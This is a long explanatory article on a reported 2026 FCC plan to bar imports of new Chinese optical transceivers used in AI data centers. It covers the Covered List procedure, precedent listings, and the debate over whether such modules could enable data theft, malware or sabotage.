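# The FCC's planned import ban on Chinese optical transceivers: legal authority and procedure

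## What was reported in August 2026

On 4 August 2026, Reuters, citing four unnamed sources, reported that the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese optical transceivers. These small plug-in modules convert electrical signals to light and back at each end of a fiber link, and AI data centers use very large numbers of them to connect their machines. The sources said that officials hoped to publish the measure before the end of 2026 and have it take effect immediately, but that the draft was not final and the FCC could still change or drop it.

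The ban would apply only to new models. According to *美国拟禁止进口中国新款光模块，影响几何？* (2026), published the next day by the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经), models that already have FCC approval and ship in volume would not be affected, and manufacturers from outside China could obtain exemptions. The reason given was cybersecurity, including the fear that Chinese equipment could be used to steal data or disrupt AI computing. China's embassy in Washington responded that Beijing would take all necessary measures if the United States seriously harmed Chinese interests.

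All of this came from a leak. The FCC had published no text, opened no docket (the numbered public file for documents and comments on a matter) and invited no comments. Innolight, a Chinese company, is the world's largest seller of Ethernet transceivers for data centers. 钛媒体's *中际旭创回应“美国光模块禁令”影响*, a brief item on a Chinese technology news site, reports that someone called Innolight's securities office as an investor on 5 August. The company replied that it had checked and that the FCC had issued no restrictions in this field. It declined to discuss the effects of a ban that did not yet exist. Its shares were down 7.93% during trading that day.

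A week after the Reuters story, the computing site Tom's Hardware published Martindale (2026), *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers*. The headline used "proposes" loosely. In American administrative law, an agency proposes a rule when it publishes a notice that describes what it has in mind and gives the public time to respond. The FCC had not done that for a ban on Chinese transceivers. The market research firm TrendForce, in an analysis carried by the electronics trade outlet I-Connect007, pointed out that nobody outside the government knew what would count as a "new model" or a "Chinese manufacturer", or whether there would be a transition period. TrendForce thought it was too early to read the plan as a comprehensive ban.

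A separate FCC proposal appeared on August 7, three days after the Reuters report, and is easy to mistake for the reported draft. This proposal, the Third Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking in FCC 26-50 (ET Docket 21-232), deals with the security of communications equipment in general. *FCC 26-50 extends US tech controls to chips, optical transceivers* (Li, 2026) describes a framework that covers chips, modules, software and firmware. Unlike the notice, the reported draft has no published text or docket, and it concerns one kind of product from one country.

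The July rules and the draft ban that Reuters reported are separate measures, so finishing the rules did not settle the ban. The FCC's own wording made the two easier to confuse, because the July order that accompanied the notice gave optical transceivers as an example of the components it was concerned with. Fierce Network's *Ban on data center transceiver imports would be ‘terrible,’ analysts say* quoted the order and added that any connection with the reported ban was unclear. In September, *FCC靴子落地，国产光模块可以松一口气了？*, from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, treated the publication of the July rules as the end of the August scare because the rules did not name the leading Chinese transceiver makers.

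### What an optical transceiver does

Machines in a data center can exchange data as electrical signals over copper cable or as light through glass fiber. Copper is cheap and reliable, but at the speeds AI computing needs, its signal fades within a few meters. Fiber carries the signal across a building or a campus. Chips work with electricity, so a transceiver at each end of the fiber converts between electrical signals and light, as Stanciuc (2026) explained in *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says*, a report on the draft. The usual type is a metal-cased module about as long as a finger, which a technician plugs into a server or a network switch (the machine that directs traffic between servers).

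Four parts of a transceiver module matter for the arguments about a ban: the signal processor, the laser, the photodetector and the microcontroller. On the sending side, the signal processor shapes the stream of bits from the switch for transmission, and the laser supplies the light that carries it into the fiber. At the far end, a photodetector turns the light back into an electrical current, and a signal processor corrects the distortion picked up on the way and recovers the bits. The microcontroller is a very small computer that runs the module's firmware, its built-in software. It starts the laser and keeps it within its working range, monitors temperature and light levels, and reports them to the switch. In many modules the operator can also load new firmware through it. Traffic normally passes through the signal processor and not through the microcontroller, and this separation affects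 what a tampered module could do.

Chinese transceivers rarely contain only Chinese parts. 华尔街见闻 noted that many of the signal processors come from American companies such as Marvell and Broadcom. An anonymous network equipment vendor quoted in Fierce Network's *Proposed U.S. ban on Chinese optical transceivers threatens AI data center boom* said that most of the lasers, however, come through China, and that the impact of a ban would therefore vary "pretty wildly" depending on whether it covered finished modules or the parts inside them.

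The number of modules depends on how engineers wire an AI cluster. Training a large model uses thousands of accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) that must keep exchanging intermediate results, and a slow link can delay the rest. Operators therefore often build networks that let every accelerator send at full speed at once. Such a network has several layers of switches, and each layer needs enough links to carry the traffic of all the accelerators below it.

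If *N* accelerators with one network port each are connected through *L* layers of switches, and every link runs at the same speed, each layer adds *N* links, for a total of *N* × *L*. Each fiber link needs a transceiver at both ends, so an all-fiber network needs 2 × *N* × *L* transceivers. For 100,000 accelerators and three layers of switches, that is 300,000 links and 600,000 transceivers.

This is an idealized count. Real clusters need fewer modules where copper covers the shortest links, where one module serves two ports, or where the operator accepts less capacity in the network's upper layers. They need more if each accelerator has several ports or if storage runs on a separate network. Under most assumptions, modules still outnumber accelerators, and a shortage of these fairly inexpensive parts could leave very expensive chips idle.

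Chinese companies make most of the world's supply. Stanciuc put their share at two thirds. TrendForce estimated, in I-Connect007, that Chinese module makers will have about 56% of global contract manufacturing capacity in 2026. Three exporters that serve North America (Innolight, Eoptolink and Cambridge Industries Group) together account for about 46% of the world total. The two estimates measure different things, and neither is a share of American purchases. The full headline of Martindale's article gives the 56% as China's "global market share", but TrendForce's figure was for contract manufacturing capacity.

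### The FCC, the Covered List and equipment authorization

Congress created the FCC in 1934 to regulate communications by wire and radio. The FCC also regulates everyday electronics because almost any digital circuit emits some radio energy, which can disturb broadcasts or phone calls if it is strong enough. The agency sets limits on these emissions and requires suppliers to show that their devices meet them. An optical transceiver has no antenna and sends its data as light, but it still emits radio energy because its electronics switch billions of times a second. Since 2020, Congress and the FCC have added security rules to this technical check, which is how the FCC came to be drafting a measure about AI data centers.

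Those security rules center on the Covered List. The FCC defines it as a list of communications equipment and services that pose an unacceptable risk to US national security or the safety of US persons, according to one of the sources specified in the Secure Networks Act, enacted in March 2020. The FCC maintains the list, but it can add an entry only after a body named in the Act makes a finding, known as a national security determination.

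For years the entries mostly named companies, such as the Chinese manufacturers Huawei, ZTE and Hikvision (producer-based listings). More recently the FCC has also listed whole classes of equipment by where they are made (production-location listings). It added new foreign-produced consumer routers on 23 March 2026, according to The National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Consumer Routers to Banned Equipment List* (2026). On 28 July, a week before the Reuters story, it added advanced robotic devices and power inverters, which convert direct current from sources such as solar panels into alternating current. The FCC's notice covers inverters made abroad "regardless of the nationality of the producer", unless the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security clears a particular product or class of products.

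Nobody outside the government knows which form a transceiver entry would take. Fierce Network suggested that the FCC might put Innolight and Eoptolink on the list by name. The exemptions that 财经 mentioned fit better with a listing by place of production, though this is only an inference. If the list named only Chinese firms, other manufacturers could sell without an exemption, whereas a listing by place of production could cover a Western company that assembles its modules in China.

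Most electronic devices need an approval called equipment authorization before anyone may import, market or sell them in the United States. The FCC no longer grants it to equipment on the Covered List, as Congress directed in the Secure Equipment Act of 2021, so a listing works in practice as an import ban. According to *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, devices authorized before a listing may normally stay on the market, but any new model or variant needs a new authorization.

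That rule probably explains why the people who spoke to Reuters described a ban on *new* models. It also means that the ban's effect would grow over time. Transceivers that carry 800 gigabits per second already have authorization and ship to American customers in volume, 财经 reported, while the first 1.6-terabit modules might or might not count as new, depending on the FCC's definition. Buyers could keep ordering the older modules for a while. But the industry is already testing the next generation, at 3.2 terabits per second, and a data center designed around the faster parts cannot simply use the older ones instead.

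### Status in early December 2026

The ban was still only planned as of 18 November 2026, the latest date for which its status is firmly known. On 11 November, Kitson (2026) reported in *Microsoft opposes proposed US ban on Chinese data centre components*, citing Reuters, that Microsoft was urging the Trump administration to reconsider. A week later, people briefed on the matter said the administration intended to go ahead despite objections from Amazon, Google, Meta and other technology companies, according to AsiaOne's *Trump's China data centre curb advances despite Amazon, Google, Meta lobbying* (2026).

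No FCC notice adding Chinese transceivers to the Covered List has come to light since then. On 20 August, after the Reuters story, the FCC issued a Covered List notice about power inverters. Officials said in August that they hoped to publish the transceiver measure in 2026. If that is still their plan, they have less than a month left.

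## Who can add equipment to the Covered List

The FCC has not announced which legal power it would use against Chinese transceivers, but Arnold & Porter's *The FCC's Next Move on Supply Chain Security* (2026), a briefing from early September, says a ban "likely would be implemented through the Covered List". Three industry officials also told POLITICO that the administration might put transceivers on its list of foreign companies and equipment that it considers a security risk, according to E&E News' *Trump's China crackdown could target AI data center gear*. The details Reuters reported match recent listings, which applied to new models, took effect immediately and allowed for exemptions.

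If the lawyers are right, the FCC alone cannot start the process of adding equipment to the Covered List. *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), the FCC's July order on equipment security, addresses a request from a commenter, Chris McGuire, to list every chipmaker whose products Congress had restricted in government purchasing under a 2022 defense law. The FCC replied that it "lacks the authority to add to the Covered List on its own initiative". It added that it would stop authorizing devices that contain those companies' chips if a body with the legal power to do so made a determination about their communications equipment.

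In August the FCC was most likely drafting the notice that would put someone else's determination into effect. In July it published its notice on inverters and robots one day after the determinations arrived, which would be hard to do unless staff had started writing beforehand.

The FCC claims some security powers of its own under the Communications Act, the 1934 law under which it regulates radio devices. In the July order, it argued that the act lets it consider national security when deciding what to authorize, and it used that argument to extend existing Covered List bans to certain components. It declined to ban components from every company under a foreign adversary's control because it had little supporting evidence, but it left the question open. The FCC could conceivably ban Chinese transceivers on this basis, but that would be a different and probably slower process than the one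 Reuters described.

### The four sources of a determination

Congress set out the procedure in section 2 of the Secure Networks Act (47 U.S.C. § 1601). The FCC must list communications equipment "if and only if" the equipment meets two conditions. First, one of four sources must have found that it poses an unacceptable risk to national security or to the safety of US persons. Second, it must meet at least one of three risk criteria.

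| Source | Who or what qualifies | Recent or notable use |
|---|---|---|
| Interagency body | Any executive branch body with appropriate national security expertise, including the Federal Acquisition Security Council | Drones, routers, inverters and robots, 2025–2026 |
| Commerce Department | A determination under Executive Order 13873, on the technology supply chain | None of the listings by place of production |
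| Congress | Equipment defined in section 889(f)(3) of the defense law for fiscal year 2019 | Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies, 2021 |
| National security agency | Homeland Security, Defense, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the National Security Agency or the FBI | The revised inverter entry, August 2026 |

The interagency route is the least restrictive. The definitions in the U.S. Code require only "an interagency body established in the executive branch", so the White House can convene one when it wants a determination. The law firm Wiley noted in *In Unexpected, First-of-Its-Kind Action* (2025) that the group behind the drone listing had no public name.

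Congress can also add to the list through new legislation. Section 1709 of a defense law enacted on 23 December 2024 gave the national security agencies one year to decide whether equipment from the Chinese drone makers DJI and Autel posed an unacceptable risk. If no agency decided in time, the FCC had to list the equipment. The FCC listed it on 22 December 2025, a day before the deadline, after an interagency determination. Congress could set the same kind of deadline for a transceiver maker.

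Once the FCC receives a determination, it has little choice about listing the equipment. Congress wrote that the agency "shall" list it and must rely solely on the determinations. Morrison Foerster read this to mean that the FCC must implement what the security agencies decide. If the source of a determination withdraws it, the FCC must also remove the entry, unless another determination supports it.

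Reuters' sources said in August that the FCC could still alter or drop the draft. It can do so while the other agencies are still deliberating, but after a formal determination it would need a legal reason not to act. The decision therefore lies mostly with the White House and the security agencies, which may be why Microsoft took its objections to the administration.

### The three risk tests

Equipment meets the second condition if it is capable of any one of the following, which section 1601(b)(2) labels (A) to (C):

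- (A) routing or redirecting user data traffic, or permitting visibility into user data that it transmits or handles;
- (B) causing a remote disruption to the network of a provider of advanced communications service;
- (C) otherwise posing an unacceptable risk to national security or to the safety of US persons.

The switch, not the transceiver, chooses where traffic goes, so the agencies would have to rely on the second half of test (A). They could argue that a tampered signal processor would expose user data, because the processor handles every bit that passes through the module. Critics could answer that a module can handle data without letting an outsider see it.

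Under test (B), the agencies could point to the module's firmware, because anyone who could reach it from outside might be able to turn off the laser and cut the link. But the test concerns the network of a "provider of advanced communications service", which the U.S. Code defines as someone who provides that service to US customers. A broadband company plainly qualifies, while a company that trains AI models on its own cluster might not, at least for that part of its network.

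Test (C) avoids both problems. It repeats almost word for word the finding that the determination must already contain, so an agency that has declared a transceiver an unacceptable risk has mostly met the test. The FCC relies on this breadth. In the July proceeding, the wireless industry group CTIA argued that component restrictions should apply only to parts that route or reveal user data, and the FCC answered that meeting any one of the three tests is enough.

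The recent notices contain little analysis of whether individual products meet these tests. Instead, a footnote to the Covered List limits every category entry to equipment that can perform at least one of the functions in (A) to (C). A manufacturer could in theory use the footnote to argue that a particular transceiver falls outside a listing, but that argument would be difficult to win because (C) is so open-ended.

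### Whether a transceiver is communications equipment

The Covered List can include only "communications equipment or service". In the Act, Congress defined this as equipment or service "essential to the provision of advanced communications service", which roughly means broadband. The FCC's definition is wider. Under eCFR's *§ 1.50001 Definitions*, the online text of the agency's rule, the equipment must have electronic components and be used in fixed or mobile networks that provide advanced communications service at 200 kilobits per second or more in at least one direction.

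Transceivers easily meet the speed threshold, which an 800-gigabit module exceeds by a factor of four million. The module's location could matter more. A module that connects a data center to the internet, or that a telephone company installs in its own network, easily fits the definition. But one that links accelerators inside a training cluster carries no customer's broadband traffic, and a lawyer could argue that it is not "essential" to anybody's service.

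Recent practice supports the broad reading, since the FCC has already applied the Act to solar inverters and robot vacuum cleaners. The robot determination seems to reflect the definition. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the listing covers a robot only if it has a network component capable of at least 200 kilobits per second in either direction, the same threshold as in the FCC's rule. If a vacuum cleaner can qualify through its network connection, a device that only carries data should qualify too, unless a court rejects the FCC's reading.

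### From named companies to classes of goods

The FCC published the first Covered List on 12 March 2021, the one-year deadline set by the Secure Networks Act. The list named five Chinese companies that Congress had already named in section 889. The entries for Huawei and ZTE covered their telecommunications equipment in general, while those for Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua applied only to certain uses, such as public safety and the surveillance of critical infrastructure. In 2022 the FCC added products from the Russian security company Kaspersky and services from several Chinese telephone companies.

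Until 22 December 2025, every entry on the Covered List depended on who made the equipment or provided the service. On that date, the FCC listed drones and their critical components made in any foreign country, so the listing covered French drones as well as Chinese ones. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) pointed out that neither the FCC's notice nor the determination behind it mentioned "countries of concern" or "foreign adversaries".

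The entry was too broad, and the administration soon began to narrow it. On 7 January 2026, after new determinations from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), the FCC exempted drones on a Pentagon list of approved models and drones that counted as domestic products under federal purchasing rules. Those exemptions were to last for a year, but the FCC later extended them to January 2028. It also removed toy drones from the entry.

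Routers followed on 23 March 2026. Covington's *FCC Adds Routers Produced in a Foreign Country to Its Covered List* (2026) reports that the determination was based on a supply chain weakness that could disrupt the economy, critical infrastructure and defense, and on a cybersecurity risk to infrastructure and individuals. The list entry refers only to "routers", but it uses the determination's definition, which covers consumer-grade devices meant mainly for homes and excludes large data center routers. Anyone reading a future transceiver entry would also need to check the definition, because the product name may suggest a much wider ban.

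Inverters and advanced robotic devices were added to the list on 28 July. According to Arnold & Porter, the robotics entry includes vacuum cleaners, pool cleaners and lawn mowers that weigh more than 4.4 pounds and meet the other criteria. For both products, the interagency body cited supply chain weakness and cybersecurity, as it had for routers. The supply chain argument is easy to apply to transceivers because it is based on dependence on foreign factories and requires no evidence of tampering.

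The FCC still lists individual companies. It added a telephone service provider, Digitalsystem Technology, by name on 7 July 2026, and the DJI and Autel entry of December 2025 identifies its targets by reference to the defense law. An entry naming Innolight or Eoptolink would therefore also have precedents.

### The Commerce Department's alternative

The Commerce Department has a power that seems better suited to banning Chinese transceivers. Under Executive Order 13873, which President Trump signed in May 2019, it can prohibit transactions in information and communications technology that has links to a foreign adversary and poses a serious enough risk. Commerce makes the finding and issues the ban itself, and it can target China without first restricting goods from other countries. Because its bans don't depend on FCC authorization, they could also cover sales of models that the FCC approved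 years ago. The FCC, however, can act faster once it has a determination, and its authorization system already covers most electronics. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) attributed the administration's preference for the Covered List to "breadth, speed, flexibility and resilience".

Lawyers had noticed this preference before the transceiver story. In April, Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026) described the router listing as an apparent shift away from the Commerce program. In August, the lawyer Peter Jeydel wrote in Law360's *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept* (2026) that the Commerce office responsible had imposed no new restrictions since Trump's second term began, despite years of work in many of the same areas. Sherman (2026), in *Another Misstep in U.S.-China Tech Security Policy*,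 cited a Wall Street Journal report that the administration had pushed out two of the office's key officials by late January.

Before the reported draft, the administration had planned to restrict sales of Chinese data center equipment. It shelved the plan in February 2026 to avoid antagonizing Beijing before an April meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, according to Semafor's *Trump administration holds off on China tech curbs* (2026), which credited Reuters. The Standard's *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs*, a fuller account of the same news, adds that the administration also paused a proposed ban on routers made by TP-Link. The Commerce office usually handles such restrictions, so the data center measure was probably a Commerce project too.

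The FCC added consumer routers from every foreign country to the Covered List less than six weeks after the news that the TP-Link ban was on hold. The new measure did not mention TP-Link or China, but Morrison Foerster observed that people widely understood the recent listings in general to be about Chinese products. The data center restrictions may have taken a similar path, from a measure shelved in February to an FCC draft in August, but no official has confirmed that the two are connected.

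### The inverter listing, step by step

The power inverter case is the best guide to how a transceiver listing might proceed, because the FCC published a notice at each stage. First, the White House convened an interagency body that included several national security agencies. On 27 July 2026, this body sent the FCC a determination on foreign-made inverters. In it, the body warned that foreign companies could use the devices' remote connections to switch them off, extract data or give foreign governments access.

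The FCC's Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau, the staff office that maintains the list, published its notice the next day. The Bureau found that the document was a "specific determination" under the Act and concluded that it therefore had to list the inverters (FCC, 2026). It adopted the interagency body's definitions unchanged and attached the determination as an appendix. The entry took effect immediately, without a vote by the commissioners or a chance for the public to comment beforehand.

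The original definition lasted 23 days. On 19 August the Department of War, this time acting alone, sent a second determination. The bureau again published the result a day later, in a notice that narrowed the entry to inverters that work in parallel with the public electricity grid (FCC, 2026). The department reasoned that an inverter with no grid connection could cause only local trouble. The entry also stopped covering inverters that qualify for a particular domestic manufacturing tax credit, because the department decided that they should not count as foreign-produced.

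In another respect, the department made the definition wider, or at least clearer. The July version mentioned inverters with components for Wi-Fi, cellular, Bluetooth "or other similar connection". The August version expressly includes Ethernet and other wired connections, along with inverters that have no such component but are designed to accept one.

The FCC treated the second determination both as a clarification of the first and as a new finding by the Department of War under its own authority as a national security agency. A single department can therefore change an entry that several agencies created together. If the first transceiver definition proved too broad, the department could change it within weeks, and could also tighten it.

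### What a transceiver listing would require

The first requirement is a determination about transceivers. An interagency body is the most likely source, because all four listings by place of production began with one. The Department of War or one of the other security agencies could also issue a determination alone.

In June 2026, according to Arnold & Porter, the department added at least one major transceiver producer to the Section 1260H list, its yearly list of companies it identifies as Chinese military companies. That does not give the FCC grounds to act, because the list is not among the four sources in the Secure Networks Act. Identifying a company as a Chinese military company is also different from finding that its equipment poses an unacceptable risk. However, the department could cite the same facts in a new determination.

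The agencies would then have to define what they were banning. In July the FCC accepted the other agencies' definitions without changes, so the wording that matters most to transceiver companies would probably come from outside the FCC. The definition would have to specify whether "optical transceiver" means only the finished module, and whether the ban depends on the company or the place of manufacture. Arnold & Porter expected that a listing similar to recent ones would cover transceivers made in any foreign country, including American designs assembled abroad, with a path to Conditional Approvals.

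The FCC could then finish its part in a day. The bureau would find that the determination met the Act's requirements, add the entry and publish a notice with the determination attached. Staff would probably also issue a waiver, as they did for drones, routers, inverters and robots, so that already authorized modules could keep receiving firmware updates.

No determination on optical transceivers is publicly known. Arnold & Porter wrote on 2 September that the FCC had announced no transceiver listing. Later updates in Digital Policy Alert's *Addition of foreign-produced power inverters and advanced robotic devices*, an online timeline of regulatory changes, concern approvals for particular robots and routers. The lack of a published determination is weak evidence about how far the work has progressed, because the FCC released the inverter determination only when it published the listing. Companies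 that buy or make transceivers might therefore get no official warning before a ban takes effect.

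## The national-security reasons and the replies to them

The government has not published a determination, so the only account of its reasons comes from the unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters. Schuman (2026) relayed those reasons in *With FCC ban on new Chinese-made optical transceivers for DCs likely*, an article on the trade site Network World. Officials want to stop Chinese firms from stealing data, installing malware or disrupting service at US data centers. They also want to act before Chinese parts become as hard to remove as Huawei's telecom equipment was.

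At least one outside expert, Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies, publicly supported the idea. He told Reuters that "transceivers definitely pose a risk" and that the data center supply chain should be secure from the start, according to Tom's Hardware's *US mulling ban on key Chinese networking tech* (2026). In the remarks quoted there, he did not explain how anyone would use a module to do harm.

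Service disruption is the most plausible of the three harms, and data theft is the least. There is no publicly known case of a tampered optical transceiver, so both sides argue from how the hardware works and from attacks on other devices.

### What supporters told the FCC

The fullest public arguments for treating transceivers as a risk come from the proceeding behind the FCC's July order. David Feith and Michael Sobolik, scholars at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, asked the agency to stop authorizing devices that contain certain parts made by companies on the Covered List. Chris McGuire separately made a very similar request. Both comments included optical transceivers among the parts an attacker could exploit.

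Neither Innolight nor Eoptolink is on the Covered List, so a rule limited to listed companies would not affect their modules. The Hudson Institute had suggested a broader rule that would have covered Chinese transceiver makers in general, but the FCC declined to adopt it.

Feith and Sobolik argued that these parts are hidden inside larger systems, so users do not know where the parts came from. They warned of remote access and data collection, and said the risks were "particularly pronounced with data centers". McGuire wrote that such a part runs its own firmware beneath the device's operating system, where a compromise is more powerful, lasts longer and is harder to detect.

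McGuire also pointed out that a single actor anywhere in a chip's design or manufacture could introduce the defect. This is a reason to worry about Chinese parts, but it also suggests that a ban on finished Chinese modules would leave a gap, because a module assembled by a Western company can contain Chinese components.

The FCC agreed with these commenters and added its own explanation of why compromised hardware is hard to find. Antivirus programs, firewalls and similar tools look for malicious software and generally are not designed to detect a backdoor in a chip. Hidden logic can also lie dormant for years before something triggers it, so a test at the time of purchase might find nothing. Even after engineers discover a flaw in silicon, they often cannot patch it as they would software, and it may last as long as the device.

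To support this, the FCC cited research on hidden circuits in chips, flaws in phone modems and malware in the startup firmware of PCs. None of this research is specifically about optical transceivers. The agency also acknowledged that the harm a compromised part can do depends on its "function, privileges, and integration into the device". A transceiver has a narrow function and few privileges, so the general argument is weaker for it than for a computer's main processor.

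The industry objected that many parts never route user traffic. The FCC replied with the example of an encryption chip containing dormant malicious logic, and said that compromised parts could also create power spikes that disrupt communications. In a transceiver, a power fault would most likely disable the module or its port.

### How a switch controls a module

Cignal AI, a research firm that tracks the optical equipment market, published a rebuttal on the day of the Reuters report. It said that transceivers have no external management connection, cannot store or analyze the data passing through them, and are managed by the equipment they plug into, which is not Chinese. It concluded that there was "no bona fide security risk".

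The industry's technical standards support Cignal AI's position on the management connection. Many modern high-speed modules follow a standard that the industry group OIF sets out in its *Common Management Interface Specification (CMIS) Revision 5.3* (2024). Under this standard, a module communicates with its host (the switch or server it plugs into) over a two-wire link. The host starts each exchange, reading values such as temperature and light level from the module's memory or writing settings to it. An ordinary module has no internet address of its own and cannot use the two wires to contact its manufacturer.

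New firmware also arrives through the host. According to an OIF seminar (2024), firmware upgrades had no standard method until 2019, when CMIS 4.0 introduced commands for them. The operator gets a file from the manufacturer, and the host passes it to the module, which stores the new firmware and then runs it. To change the firmware, an outsider would therefore have to take over the host or get malicious code into a file that the operator trusts.

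The manufacturer is in a much better position, because it writes the file and can load whatever it likes at the factory. A digital signature on the update would not help, since it only proves that the file came from the manufacturer, the party US officials distrust.

The standard offers limited protection against a hostile module. Since a 2021 revision, it has barred modules from password-protecting standard features, so an intruder who controls the switch can use those features freely. The same revision added an optional command for reading firmware back from a module, but an operator cannot rely on it to detect tampering, because the module's own firmware carries out the command and malicious firmware could return a clean copy.

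The process for updating module firmware is still developing. In September 2025, OIF announced a project to define a common firmware package, along with a guide for equipment from different suppliers (OIF 2026). A common format should make updates easier to manage, but it would not help a buyer determine whether the manufacturer's code was trustworthy.

### Data theft

To steal data, a hostile module would have to read the traffic, pick out something valuable and get it out of the data center, each of which is difficult.

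The traffic normally bypasses the microcontroller and its firmware and passes through a signal processor, which is often American. A Chinese company that wanted to read the data would need to tamper with that chip, use a different one or hide an extra chip in the data path.

The volume of data makes it hard for a module to pick out what is valuable. An 800-gigabit module carries 100 gigabytes per second in each direction, enough to fill a 16-megabyte memory chip in 0.16 milliseconds, so it would have to recognize valuable data almost instantly. Ordinary signal processors are built to clean up a stream of bits and do not interpret the files or messages in it.

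Finally, the module would have to send the stolen data out of the network. It could insert packets into the normal traffic, addressed to an outside computer, but the switch would have to forward them and the network would need a route to the internet. Operators can block or detect traffic to unfamiliar destinations, and they often keep the network between accelerators separate from the one that connects to outside networks.

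Researchers have nevertheless shown that a module can do more than convert signals. In *FlexSFP*, Tulumello, Rivitti and colleagues (2025) put a programmable chip in a type of module that usually carries 10 gigabits per second. They tested the design with a simple program that rewrites packet addresses. They wanted to let operators add functions such as filtering and monitoring to old switches without replacing them, while keeping the module within the usual 1 to 3 watts.

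The researchers also described versions they had not yet built, including one that could generate its own traffic. They envisioned reprogramming a module through network packets, which would bypass the two-wire link that Cignal AI had in mind. They intended these as useful features and proposed that the module authenticate such packets, but a hostile manufacturer could build similar functions and keep them secret.

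Some commercial modules already contain small computers. The blogger benjojo examined a gigabit module that had 512 megabytes of memory and ran a full version of Linux. He compared it to a first-generation Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer. Cignal AI's statement that transceivers cannot store or analyze data fairly describes ordinary products, but nothing physically prevents a manufacturer from building one that can.

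These examples are much slower than the modules in AI data centers. An 800-gigabit module carries 80 times as much traffic as a 10-gigabit one, and its chips already produce a lot of heat. Tulumello and colleagues did not study power and heat in larger modules in detail, leaving that for future work. It is therefore unclear whether anyone could hide a useful spying function in an 800-gigabit module without the buyer noticing the extra chip, heat or power use.

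Encryption is another obstacle. Cignal AI noted that hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centers, often require MACsec, a standard that encrypts traffic between neighboring pieces of network equipment. If the switch encrypts the data before passing it to the module, the module handles only encrypted data. The module could still be used to track how much traffic flows and when, but that information is far less valuable than the data itself.

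This protection depends on the encryption happening outside the module. A module that encrypts data must first receive it unencrypted, so a compromised one could read it. In June 2026, OIF announced a project on MACsec for 1.6-terabit modules in which the module's signal processor would do the encrypting. The project is mainly relevant to coherent modules, which serve longer links such as those across a city. Cignal AI said non-Chinese companies dominate that market, which limits the exposure for now.

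*Reflecthernet* (2026) probably describes the closest published attack, though on a copper network cable rather than an optical module. An attacker could add the paper's implant during manufacturing or distribution, then point a radio signal at it and read the traffic from the reflection. The method needs no internet connection, and it recovered nearly all the data from three meters away in an office. But the tested link ran at 100 megabits per second, 8,000 times slower than an 800-gigabit module, and the attack required two antennas and a high-end radio close to the target.

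Several people in the industry doubt the spying argument. Aman Mahapatra, chief strategy officer of the consulting firm Tribeca Softtech, told Schuman that a transceiver is "a comparatively dumb device" and that the near-term espionage risk from Chinese modules already shipping is "thin". Fierce Network also noted that extracting data through a transceiver is not very easy. Breaking into the servers' software would probably be easier for a spy agency, because the data there is already organized and often unencrypted.

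### Malware

The unnamed officials did not explain what they meant by malware. They could have meant malicious firmware inside the module or an attack that spreads from the module to the switch or the servers. A manufacturer could easily install malicious firmware, but making an attack spread beyond the module is much harder.

McGuire's point about firmware beneath the operating system is less worrying for a transceiver than it sounds, because the module's firmware runs on its own microcontroller, not on the switch's processor. Controlling the module therefore does not give an attacker control of the switch the way controlling a computer's startup firmware can give control of the computer.

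An attacker would need another weakness to get further. For example, the switch's software reads data from the module, and a bug in that software might let an attacker use specially crafted data to take control of the software. A module with packet-processing hardware could also send malicious traffic to other machines. Both methods are possible in principle, but there is no public example of either involving an optical transceiver.

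*NICraft* (2025), from researchers at the German security center CISPA, showed that a network card with malicious firmware could be used to intercept, change and create packets, and also to gather information about the memory activity of programs on the computer through small differences in timing. A typical transceiver is far less capable than a network card. It plugs into the card or switch and has no direct connection to the computer's memory.

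MITRE ATT&CK's *Module Firmware*, an entry in a widely used catalog of attack methods, describes how malicious firmware in replaceable parts of industrial control systems can give an attacker lasting access. Its main example is an Ethernet card that may have its own processor, memory and operating system. The entry supports the general worry about firmware in replaceable parts, but it is weak evidence about a transceiver with a tiny microcontroller.

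Irina Tsukerman, a geopolitical analyst, took the risk more seriously. She told Schuman that modern transceivers often contain firmware, memory and management interfaces, and that an attacker could compromise updates or falsify diagnostic information. These are realistic ways to make a module misbehave, but they do not by themselves show how the attacker would reach the servers. They support concerns about disruption more than concerns about malware spreading through a data center.

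Flavio Villanustre, the security chief at LexisNexis Risk Solutions Group, proposed testing and quality controls instead of a blanket ban. Testing could catch an unexpected chip, unusual power use or suspicious behavior. But the FCC's argument about dormant logic applies to this proposal too, because testing a module that behaves normally today cannot prove that it always will.

### Disruption of service

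Sabotage requires much less than spying. The firmware already controls the laser, so a hostile manufacturer could write code that turns it off or makes the signal unreliable. The module would not need to read any traffic or send anything out, and encryption would not prevent the failure.

Cignal AI's rebuttal is weakest here. The lack of an external management connection makes it hard for someone in China to send a shutdown command, but a manufacturer could set the trigger in advance. Firmware could, for example, count a module's running hours and make it fail after a certain number. The operator might at first mistake the failures for ordinary defects.

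A coordinated shutdown would be more difficult. Operators install modules at different times, so modules programmed to fail after a set number of hours would fail over weeks or months. To make many fail together, the attacker would need a shared trigger, such as a firmware update or a signal hidden in the traffic. Operators can limit the risk from updates by testing them and installing them in stages. A hidden signal would probably require special hardware.

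AI training is vulnerable to transceiver failures because so many machines depend on each other. A single cluster of Nvidia's GB200 systems needs nearly 18,500 transceivers, according to *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank. If one percent failed at the same time, engineers would have to find and replace about 185 modules. Data centers plan for occasional failures, but they may not have enough spare modules or alternative routes to handle many at once.

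An unreliable module could be worse than a dead one, because engineers might spend days looking for the fault in cables, switches or software. A switch depends on the module for readings such as laser temperature, and malicious firmware could falsify them. But the switch can itself count errors in the data it receives, and engineers can quickly test a suspect module by replacing it.

The damage would usually be temporary. A failed transceiver stops a link but doesn't erase the data on the servers, and companies regularly save the state of long training runs so they can resume them. The greatest loss would probably be computing time on expensive chips. Recovery would take longer if the operator had bought most of its transceivers from one company and could not get replacements elsewhere.

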